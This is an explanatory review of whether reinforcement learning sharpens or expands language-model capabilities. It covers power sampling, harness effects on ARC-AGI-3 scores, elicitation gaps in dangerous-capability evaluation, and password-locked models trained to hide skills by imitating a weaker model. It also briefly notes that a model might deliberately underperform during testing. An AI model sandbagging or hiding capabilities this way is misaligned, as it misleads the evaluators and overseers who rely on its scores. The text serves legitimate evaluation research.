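On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 87% of GRPO's gain for both Qwen models. Low temperature alone recovered 67% for the mathematical model and 54% for the general one, which means that much of the improvement needs no special algorithm. The Phi results are weak evidence about RL in general, because this GRPO run hardly improved Phi's mathematics and made its code worse.

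The extra accuracy requires more computation. If an answer has $T$ tokens, ten attempted rewrites per 192-token block multiply the number of generated tokens by about $10\,T/(4 \times 192)$. Karan and Du estimate this factor at 8.84 for their average answer of 679 tokens. It grows with length and would be about 78 for an answer of 6,000 tokens.

#### Whether the power distribution explains the gains

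Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that at realistic budgets these samplers never get close to the power distribution and mostly keep whichever text is more probable. They tested a much cruder rule on Qwen2.5-7B. The model writes 16 answers in parallel, and every 64 tokens the rule keeps the four most likely partial answers and copies them. This scored 70.0% on MATH500. In the same tests, *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster sampler aimed at the power distribution, scored 70.6%, and sampling at low temperature scored 63.1%.

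They also trained models to match the power distribution. If the reward $R$ in KL-penalised RL is $\beta(\alpha - 1)\log p_0(y \mid x)$, the best distribution $p_0\, e^{R/\beta}$ becomes $p_0^\alpha$ after rescaling. This is pure sharpening, since the only reward is the starting model's own probability. This training raised the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4%. The base version collapsed into very short answers, which tend to be more probable than long ones. Some of power sampling's success may therefore depend on the sampler failing to match the power distribution.

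The gains also shrink against a stronger baseline. When Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, it gained only 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 for two Qwen3 models and a Llama model, far less than RL did. With the smaller Qwen3 model, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight runs, while ordinary sampling solved 408, so power sampling made success more reliable without solving a wider range of problems.

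A better sampler of this kind brings out the model's own ability, because it follows the same procedure for every problem and chooses between two texts using only information from the model's weights. It adds computation, much as redrafting does for a person. Karan and Du's results are therefore good evidence that these models already gave correct answers to many MATH500 problems a higher probability than wrong ones. The method helps little when the most probable answer is wrong, which is a likely reason Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain on AIME.

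### When search does much of the work

In some systems a checker guides the search from the start. An early example is FunSearch (Romera-Paredes et al., *Nature*, January 2024), in which a language model writes programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the best ones go into the prompts for the next round. AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same idea to larger pieces of code. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, a person supplies instructions, a first program and the evaluator, the model proposes changes, and the software ranks the results and keeps a varied collection of the best.

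The model may never write the final result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to write search programs, which then looked for mathematical objects within a fixed time. If a program finds a record-breaking object, the model deserves credit for the program, just as a programmer deserves credit for a chess engine that plays better than she does.

Researchers can estimate how much each part matters by changing it while keeping the others the same. *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (2026) used the same model, DeepSeek-v3.2, throughout. Accuracy on five benchmarks was 62.9% for the model alone, 75.8% with evolutionary search, and 87.0% with the full system, which also had a knowledge base.

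*CodeEvolve* (2025) instead tried different models in one search loop. The choice of model made almost no difference to packing 26 circles into a square, where the loop with an open 30-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published result (2.63598 against 2.63586, where higher is better). It made a clear difference to packing 11 hexagons, where lower is better. The Qwen model reached 4.028 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models reached 3.938, compared with AlphaEvolve's earlier 3.930.

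Such tests show what each part adds to a particular system, but they can't divide the credit into shares. When the model's success rate per attempt, $p$, is small, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is roughly $kp$. Doubling $p$ then has the same effect as doubling $k$, and if either is zero, the system never succeeds. The division of labour also changes over time. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the model designs and runs its own experiments on each candidate program, taking over some of the testing that earlier systems left to the evaluator.

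### Two scores for one model on one day

Even without an outside checker, the software around a model can greatly change its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each set used a different harness, the software that manages what the model sees from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

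| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

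ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the adapter score to show how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize doesn't claim that either score makes Astra a general intelligence. Although the two scores measure different things, many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage did this.

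OpenAI had complained about the official harness two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of long histories. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize found the same kind of effect in its own tests of Astra.

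Neither of these features tells the model which move is right. The adapter mostly gives Astra back its own earlier thinking, so the extra 37 points are unlike a gain from seeing an answer key. Harding and Sharadin's rule places the harness outside the model because ARC Prize varied it, and the 99.9% is good evidence of what the weights can do under favourable conditions. The 62.7% also measures whether the model can decide what to write down, which is a real skill but not the one most readers mean when they ask whether it can play the games.

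ARC Prize stops crediting the model alone only when it has tools. In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code and built its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools combined, partly because the human players had no such tools.

### Moving the verifier's information into the weights

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier during training so that the model can later solve problems without one. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, training slightly reduced the share of held-out problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts, where an answer key was needed to identify the correct answers, but nearly tripled the share that it solved on the first attempt without help.

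The model might have used the verifier's information to store approved answers or to learn a method that also works on other problems. Yue and colleagues' figures suggest some of both. After 150 steps, single-attempt accuracy had risen by 16.2 points on the training problems and 14.9 on the held-out ones, so nearly all of the gain carried over. After 450 steps, the gains were 32.6 and 18.1 points. Most of the gain in the last 300 steps was therefore specific to the training problems, which looks much more like storing answers.

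Comparing correct rewards with random ones shows how much of a gain depends on the verifier. At the end of OLMo-2's pretraining, Mao and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers raised accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems by an average of 79.5 points, from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3 points. The verifier's judgements therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain, and because the problems were held out, the model hadn't just stored their answers. Slightly later, in mid-training, random rewards alone raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, though four of the eight runs accounted for most of that gain. The same score after RLVR can therefore depend much more on the verifier at one checkpoint than at another.

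For simple arithmetic, it is plausible that the verifier only selected a method the model already used 2.5% of the time, as a defender of the sharpening view could argue. But selection, like sharpening, can add up over several rounds of training. If each round makes the best of 1,024 answers common before the model samples again, ten rounds could add 100 bits and reach an answer that the original model would have written once in $10^{30}$ attempts. The procedure would still be selection, but it would be wrong to call the result storage, because the original model would never in practice have written the answer for anyone to store.

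This only works if the verifier can distinguish better attempts from worse ones at every stage. AlphaEvolve's evaluators give graded scores, so a slightly better program counts as progress. RLVR with pass-or-fail rewards has to build up to the hardest problems through easier ones whose methods carry over to them.

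## The elicitation gap in capability evaluation

People who test models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software, want to know how much more a model could do if someone tried harder. A developer might test a model for a few weeks before release, but users then have months or years to find better prompts and build better tools. Evaluators call such efforts elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in an evaluation and what it would do with better elicitation.

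Let $s(e)$ be the model's true success rate under an elicitation procedure $e$. If $e_0$ is the procedure the evaluator used and $E$ is the set of all procedures within some budget, the gap is

$$G = \max_{e \in E} s(e) - s(e_0)$$

Since $e_0$ belongs to $E$, the gap can't be negative, so the success rate under $e_0$ is a lower bound on what the model can do within the budget. Nobody can try every procedure, so any gap evaluators find is also a lower bound. For example, GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 imply a gap of at least 37 points for the Standard harness. Without a budget, $E$ would include unlimited training on the task, and almost any large network would have an enormous gap.

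A measured score can still be too high. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts on 100 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly whichever prompt it gets. The best of the 50 scores will be about 61% by luck alone, so the evaluator should retest the winning prompt on new questions. Scores are also inflated when prompts give away answers or when test questions have leaked into the training data.

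The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which quotes this passage, objects that the whole point of such evaluations is to find an upper bound. A developer does need an upper bound to claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. No test can guarantee one, but evaluators can get closer by giving the model more help than its users are likely to have. Developers can also add safeguards before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. METR (2025) includes such safety margins in an example framework for developers.

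### Gains measured in training compute

To choose a margin, developers need to know how large elicitation gaps usually are. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, because a point on one benchmark may mean more than a point on another. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation $C$ scores $p^*$ with some enhancement, and an ordinary model would need computation $C'$ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is then

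$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

They ran no experiments and took the scores from other papers. For example, Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. That is a gain of more than 20, from fine-tuning that took about 0.1% of the computation used in the original training.

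| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10 |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained verifier | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
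| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1 |
| InstructGPT (training on examples and human preferences) | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied gave gains above 5, and many gave more than 20. They have little confidence in any single figure, and some may be too high because their definition of gain assumes efficient training. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Later research found that this ratio wastes computation, so an efficiently trained model could probably have matched GPT-3 with less.

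The unit is also undefined for tasks that the plain model cannot do at all. Davidson and colleagues give the examples of synthesising chemicals and playing Minecraft, which became possible only when software let a model act repeatedly and use equipment. People would be most tempted to call these cases new capabilities.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They come from models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and the gains were smaller when Davidson and colleagues repeated the step-by-step estimate with more recent models. RL-trained models now reason step by step without a special prompt, so this gap has largely closed for them. Other gaps have appeared, such as the one between Astra's two harnesses. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, still mentions research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using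 five to twenty times the training computation would. Those numbers resemble Davidson and colleagues' figures, but in their paper 5 and 20 are mostly minimums, not the ends of a range.

Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider hazardous. If a developer expects later enhancements with a gain of 10, it could ask whether a model trained with ten times the computation would be safe to release.

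### Skills behind a password

Evaluators can measure a gap only after someone has found a better procedure, so it is hard to tell how often elicitation fails. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding skills on purpose. They trained a model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, knowing how well the model performed with it.

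Their main tests covered writing code, competition mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the coding test, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model unless it saw the password.

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning many times on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer carries little information. A model can't learn to program from one coding solution, so the recovered skill must have been there already. Even training the model on the weak model's answers slightly improved its accuracy on two of the four tasks.

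When the researchers locked both coding and mathematics in one model, demonstrations from one subject also helped unlock the other, even when each had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject they had never locked did little to unlock either. An evaluator who uses demonstrations of a harmless task instead of a dangerous one could therefore miss a hidden skill.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the locked model was trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, it did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below the level it reached with the password, no matter how many answers were used. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

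#### Recovery by reinforcement learning

The researchers also tried to unlock the models by rewarding correct answers, without using demonstrations. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 from each round. In the other, the model learned over 12 rounds from pairs of better and worse answers to 1,100 problems. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and finding mistakes.

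RL did worse on mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never answered correctly. When the locked model imitated random tokens, RL recovered nothing, although the password would still have produced good answers.

Both results bear on the dispute over RLVR. Someone who didn't know about the password would see the model fail most coding problems before RL and solve many of them afterward. They might conclude that RL had taught it to program, when RL had only unlocked a skill it already had. The random-token result shows that RL can also fail to elicit a skill that is fully present. Failed RL is therefore weak evidence of inability, as is a failed search for a prompt.

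#### Harder locks

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their locks against clever prompts. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built a tougher lock with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations on chosen inputs. They compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning as ways to recover the hidden skill. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered it from both kinds of lock, while steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the tougher lock. They recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

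### Why a hidden skill is a cleaner case than a rare success

When a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the success might be a lucky guess, and finding it requires a checker. A password-locked skill avoids both problems because the model succeeds reliably once it sees the password. The password doesn't change the model's weights, and it can't contain the answers because it is the same for every problem. Philosophers would call the lock a mask, meaning that it hides an ability that is still intact.

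Greenblatt and colleagues' definitions reflect this. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the capability itself, so it can ask for a professional translation from French but can't include a French dictionary. A capability is hidden from people who don't know a prompt that reveals it. By these definitions, a base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 samples under every prompt doesn't possess the capability, even though its pass@k is high at large $k$.

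Natural cases are rarely this clear, because nobody has a password to prove that the skill is there. The closest thing to a password so far is Wang and colleagues' "Okay" cue.

Artificial locks may also be unusually easy to open. The researchers first trained the strong model for the task, so the hidden skill may be closer to the surface than one a model picked up incidentally in pretraining. The lock may be a simple rule that depends on the password. The weak answers also still imitated good ones to some extent, which gave RL some early successes to build on. RL might not get those successes from a model that wasn't deliberately locked.

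In a smaller experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models to apply chains of 32 simple functions, and hid 16 of the functions behind a password. Some models learned all the functions before the lock was added, while others had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as many demonstrations, though still a small number.

Researchers can use password-locked models to measure how often a method finds a skill that is present, but not how often the same method teaches a skill that was absent. They need both measurements before they can treat quick learning as evidence of latency. In the toy task, they could get the second by training another model from scratch without showing it the 16 hidden functions, then giving it the same demonstrations as the locked model. If it learned the functions much more slowly, quick learning would be good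 evidence that a model already had the skill.

### What the guidance counts as elicitation

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, defines model elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities", along with its tendencies and effects, so that evaluators can measure the full range the model is likely to attain. This wording makes sense for someone who needs to know what others could get the model to do, but a researcher studying what RL teaches would find it odd, since enhancing a capability sounds like the opposite of revealing one.

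Developers who sign the code must use state-of-the-art elicitation to keep the risk of underestimating a model low. Examples include more computation per answer, tools, better prompts and fine-tuning. At a minimum, the elicitation must match what relevant misusers could do and how people are likely to use the model. Evaluators should also get enough time, with 20 working days as the suggested minimum for most risks, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores.

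Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers against these rules and records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and scoring over five attempts. A model might also deliberately underperform during a test. The code treats this as a form of deception, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists it as a research topic.

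Other evaluators and researchers draw the line in different places.

| Source | Purpose | Changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | To "unlock or enhance" latent abilities | None among its examples, which include prompts, tools, choosing among several answers and groups of models |
| European Commission | To measure what a model can likely attain | Fine-tuning |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | To recover hidden capabilities | Fine-tuning and RL, but not very large runs |
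| Davidson and colleagues, who speak of "enhancements" | To improve a finished model cheaply | Fine-tuning and RL from human preferences |

Researchers can label the same training differently. In 2022, Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on carefully cleaned scientific text, using about 10% of the computation of its original training. Greenblatt and colleagues cite this as an example of fine-tuning that teaches new capabilities, while Davidson and colleagues classify it as a post-training enhancement. Davidson and colleagues also estimate nearly the same compute-equivalent gain for step-by-step prompting and for learning from a larger model. The prompt doesn't change the weights, but the larger model's explanations may add something the smaller model lacked, as Yue and colleagues' distillation results suggest.

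Suppose 500 demonstrations raise a model's score on a hacking test from 5% to 70%. An evaluator will report 70% as what the model can do with elicitation, because an attacker with the weights could do the same fine-tuning. For a researcher studying learning, the result is ambiguous, because the demonstrations may have either uncovered a skill or taught one. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly note that when fine-tuning undoes safety training, it is often unclear whether the fine-tuning is "eliciting hidden capabilities or re-introducing them".

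When evaluators say that fine-tuning elicited a capability, this is evidence for the sharpening view only if they also showed that the model had the skill before. The sharpening view also gives no reason to worry less about safety, because a dangerous behaviour that RL makes common is just as dangerous whether RL created it or it already appeared once in 10,000 samples.

The skills evaluators need to test for can change even while the model's weights stay the same. If a company offers a model only through a website, most users can change its prompts and tools but not its weights, so they may be unable to elicit a skill that appears only after fine-tuning. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune them, so evaluators need to test for that skill too.

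## Stating the sharpening view so that evidence could refute it

Evaluators can choose whichever definition of elicitation suits their purpose, as long as they state it before testing. In the dispute over RLVR, people often settle on a definition of capability after seeing the results. If an RL-trained model solves problems that its base model missed in 256 attempts, a defender of the sharpening view can say that 256 attempts were too few. If the base model catches up at 10,000 attempts, a defender of the expansion view can say that capability meant solving the problems reliably all along. Both replies are reasonable, but if people can adopt them after seeing the results, no result can refute either view.

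The table shows whether each of five results counts as a new capability under five definitions of having a capability. "Open" means the study did not include a test that would decide this.

| Result | Any positive probability | A success within $k$ samples | Success on the first attempt | Reliable success under some prompt that doesn't give the answer away | Ability to do each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
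| Yue and colleagues' run on olympiad problems | No | No at $k = 256$ | Yes | Open | Open |
| AceReason-Nemotron's four AIME24 problems | No | Yes at $k = 64$, no at $k = 5{,}120$ | Open | Open | Open |
| RL on Olmo-3-7B, whose MATH-500 gain a two-token cue matches | No | Probably not | Yes | No | No |
| Yuan and colleagues' five-function string problems | No | Yes at $k = 1{,}024$ | Yes, slightly | Open | No |
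| Qu's Gemma model, taught F and G separately | No | Yes at $k = 64$ on held-out problems | Yes | Open | No |

Every row contains both a yes and a no, so people can reach opposite verdicts without disputing a single measurement.

### Four precise versions

#### Strict support

The strictest version of the sharpening view is that RL never gives a positive probability to an answer that had zero probability before. An answer whose probability rose from zero would refute it. But without truncated sampling, softmax gives every answer a positive probability in any model, trained or random, so no such answer can exist, and this version is useless as a claim about pretraining.

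#### No gain at a fixed budget

A more useful version names a benchmark, a number of samples $k$ and a margin $m$ before training, and predicts that

$$\text{pass@}k(\text{trained}) \le \text{pass@}k(\text{base}) + m$$

A gain larger than $m$ that holds up across repeated training runs would refute it.

One weakness of this version is that a benchmark can leave little room for a gain. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already solved 95.4% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so training could have added at most 4.6 points. Because pass@k is an average over problems, it also stays the same if training makes 50 problems solvable and 50 others unsolvable. The result would not refute this version, even though the model can now solve 50 problems that it could not solve before.

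#### A stated transformation of the base model

Taken literally, "sharpening" means that the trained model's distribution is a transformation of the base model's distribution. The claim is empty unless it specifies the transformation, because for any trained model $q$ and base model $p_0$, we can define a reward $R = \beta \log (q/p_0)$ for which the penalised RL formula gives exactly $q$. Li and Liu use the same step to describe supervised fine-tuning as a reweighting of the base model. A testable version therefore has to specify a rule that has few adjustable parameters and uses no information about which answers are correct.

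Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, supply such a rule. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, a score computed from the base model alone. The self-reward could be the model's own judgement of an answer, but their theory mainly uses the log-probability of the whole response:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

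A perfectly sharpened model would always give the response that is most likely under the base model. Huang and colleagues call a model $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if it gives a most likely response with probability at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts.

Huang and colleagues argue that a model can improve by learning from its own scores, even though the scores add no information, because the obstacle to better responses is computation. Scoring a given response is easy, but finding the most likely one among all possible responses is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no known algorithm always does it efficiently. Ordinary sampling may therefore rarely produce a response that the model would score highly. In their tests on seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 responses and keeping the most likely one often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token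 at each step.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that penalised RL with this self-reward targets the power distribution that Karan and Du tried to sample from. The exponent is $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$, so their $\alpha = 4$ corresponds to $\beta = 1/3$.

Sharpening of this kind also depends on what the base model covers. Write $y^\star(x)$ for the most likely response to prompt $x$. The coverage coefficient is

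$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p_0(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the most likely response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and scores the samples needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. They also show that RL with deliberate exploration can sometimes avoid the limit.

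None of this involves a verifier. If RLVR only sharpened a model in this sense, checking the answers would be unnecessary. The power distribution also makes a precise prediction about any two complete answers $a$ and $b$ to the same problem:

$$\log \frac{q(a \mid x)}{q(b \mid x)} = \alpha \log \frac{p_0(a \mid x)}{p_0(b \mid x)}$$

If a wrong solution starts out 10 times more likely than a correct one, power sharpening with $\alpha = 4$ should make it 10,000 times more likely. No exponent above zero can reverse the order. So if RLVR makes the correct solution more likely than the wrong one, it has done something power sharpening cannot. To test this, researchers would have to compare the probabilities of whole solutions, because many different solutions can share a final answer.

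A looser test is whether the transformation matches the trained model's scores. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) repeated Karan and Du's comparison and also found that sampling alone recovers a substantial part of the gains from RL. Power sampling improved a GRPO-trained model less than one without GRPO training, which fits the idea that GRPO has already done some of the same sharpening. But Karan and Du report that their sampler's outputs stay varied over many samples and that it clearly beats GRPO on pass@k. Talwar and colleagues also found that modest fine-tuning towards the power distribution raises pass@k. The transformation therefore gives scores close to RL's when the model has one attempt at a problem, but not when it has many.

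The weakness of this version is that refuting one transformation does not refute the others. A defender can propose a different self-reward, such as one that corrects for length, and each proposal needs its own test.

#### No transfer to problems the base model never solves

The last version concerns held-out problems that the base model failed to solve in $n$ samples. It predicts that the trained model, given $n$ samples, will solve no more of these problems than the base model would in a second set of $n$ samples. A trained model that solved clearly more of them would refute this version.

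The second set matters because some problems go unsolved in the first test by chance. A problem with a success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 samples. Given another 256 samples, the untrained model would have a 54% chance of solving it at least once. Without this control, a model that had not changed would appear to solve new problems.

This version is weak when $n$ is small. Cai and colleagues calculate that a problem with no successes in 256 samples could still have a success rate of about 1.2%. At that rate, about one in eleven GRPO groups of eight samples would contain a correct answer, so training could simply amplify it.

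### Studies that report an expansion

#### ProRL

Liu, Diao and colleagues say that ProRL solved some tasks that the base model never did. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to letter-based two-dimensional puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks.

Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with the fixed-budget version but count against the no-transfer version. The share of questions that the model solved at least once fell from 75.3% before ProRL to 71.6% after it. However, the trained model solved 48 of the 841 questions that its starting model never solved.

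A defender of the sharpening view can reply that the starting model might have solved about as many questions in a second set of samples. This doesn't change the definition, and anyone with the models can check it. But a defender who says the starting model would have solved the 48 questions with a far larger budget is changing the definition, unless they named that budget beforehand. On the other side, an average over many benchmarks could hide a real expansion on one kind of puzzle, so Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems that strong models never solve.

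#### DELTA

Sun and colleagues built the DELTA benchmark for this purpose. One part, Manufactoria, comes from a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language with new syntax, so no model could have learned it in pretraining. In a program, pullers remove a colour from the front of the tape and choose the next step based on it, while painters add a colour to the end. In a family of problems called HAS, the program must accept the tapes that contain a given pattern, such as GGRBB.

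The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the 100 test problems at $k = 128$. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress because no program passed all its tests. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. The model improved at first but stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They then returned to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved all 100 test problems.

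The result refutes both the fixed-budget version at $k = 128$ and the no-transfer version at $n = 128$ for this model and recipe. It is unlikely to be luck, since a program has to pass every test.

At 128 samples per problem, the 100 problems produced 12,800 failures, which put the average success rate below about 0.023%. Someone could still object that 128 samples are too few, and the objection is stronger if they had already set $k$ at the number of samples that training draws. Sun and colleagues drew 768 programs per step, so 550 steps would come to about 570 programs for each of the 742 training problems. But anyone who accepted a budget of 128 and afterwards asks for 570 is changing the definition.

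A better reply is that RL succeeded because the reward was graded. The tests gave information about partly correct programs, much as the milestones did in Clay and colleagues' experiments. Without that information, RL with a pass-or-fail reward did not succeed. This reply keeps the definition of capability but narrows the claim from RL in general to RL with pass-or-fail rewards.

DELTA also provides some evidence against the narrower claim. In another experiment, it replaced the graded warm-up with easier families of problems. Models that practised basic problems and then a family about recognising repeated patterns went on to master HAS, but models that practised a similarly difficult family about reading colours as binary numbers did not. A defender of the claim could say that RL sharpened an existing skill at each stage, but that compares each stage with the previous checkpoint instead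 of the starting model, and a series of such steps can add up to an expansion.

Sun and colleagues tested wider transfer with programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. They used pass-or-fail rewards on six basic families of 1,000 problems each.

| Test problems | Success after RL |
|---|---|
| Basic, same families | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Single digits |
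| Unseen combinations of two families | 60–70% |
| Special periodic paths | Near zero |

The starting model scored near zero on the unseen combinations, but these scores are averages over only four runs per problem. A problem with no successes in four runs could still have a success rate of up to 53%. The transfer results are therefore good evidence of higher single-attempt accuracy but weak evidence about problems that the starting model never solves.

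#### Teacher solutions followed by RL

Cai and colleagues combined RL with a few solutions from a teacher and report gains at a fixed budget for all five models they tested. They trained on one set of competition problems and tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, where average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. They counted each model's failures separately and found that the starting models left 538 problems unsolved in 256 samples. The trained models solved 226 of these and failed on only 38 that the starting models had solved. In Wu and colleagues' test of ProRL, by contrast, losses far outnumbered gains.

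The counts do not fully match the paper's percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the count is 86. The figures match for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and those two models later solved 129 of their 331 unsolved problems.

A defender of the sharpening view has good reason to question the starting scores. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had already learned from a stronger model's long solutions, yet it scored only 15.2% on MATH500 in a single attempt. In Venhoff and colleagues' tests, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 78.6%. On AIME 2025, three of the five starting models scored 20% or less at pass@256, although uniform guessing would score about 23%. A token limit or a strict answer extractor probably kept correct answers from being counted. The teacher's solutions all ended with a boxed answer,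 so part of the gain may come from learning to finish and box the result. A defender can make this objection without changing the definition, because it concerns faulty measurements.

The defender can also credit the teacher, who wrote between 60 and 103 solutions per model over three rounds. That reply limits the sharpening claim to RL without outside solutions. The experiment cannot test the reply, because Cai and colleagues compared only the starting model, plain RLVR and the full method. Comparing the full method with a model trained on the teacher's solutions alone would show how much RL added.

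#### Ordinary RLVR on the hardest problems

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) used standard RLVR and, after each pass through the training data, retested problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable, both among problems like those in the training set and on a separate benchmark, while a growing number of other problems stopped being solvable. The paper concludes that RLVR adds reasoning capacity on problems that the base model cannot solve at all. But 256 failures do not show that the base model cannot solve a problem, and a second set of samples from it might have solved some of the same problems.

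In a second experiment, the researchers restricted training updates to cases with a particular number of correct answers out of eight. Updates from cases with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on both sets, whereas updates from cases with more correct answers could lower it. The comparison uses overall scores, so unlucky first samples cannot explain the gain. A defender of the sharpening view can say that the base model occasionally solved these problems and that training amplified those successes. That may well be true, but the fixed-budget version of the view predicted no gain at 256, so defending that version would require a larger $k$.

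The experiment may also help explain why studies disagree about pass@k at large $k$. The same algorithm could lower pass@k with a training set full of easy problems and raise it with a harder set.

### What would count against the expansion view

The sharpening view is the universal claim that RL *only* makes existing outputs more likely, so one clean counterexample would refute a precise version of it. The expansion view is that RL *can* add capabilities, so one clean example would establish it, but no number of failed runs could refute it.

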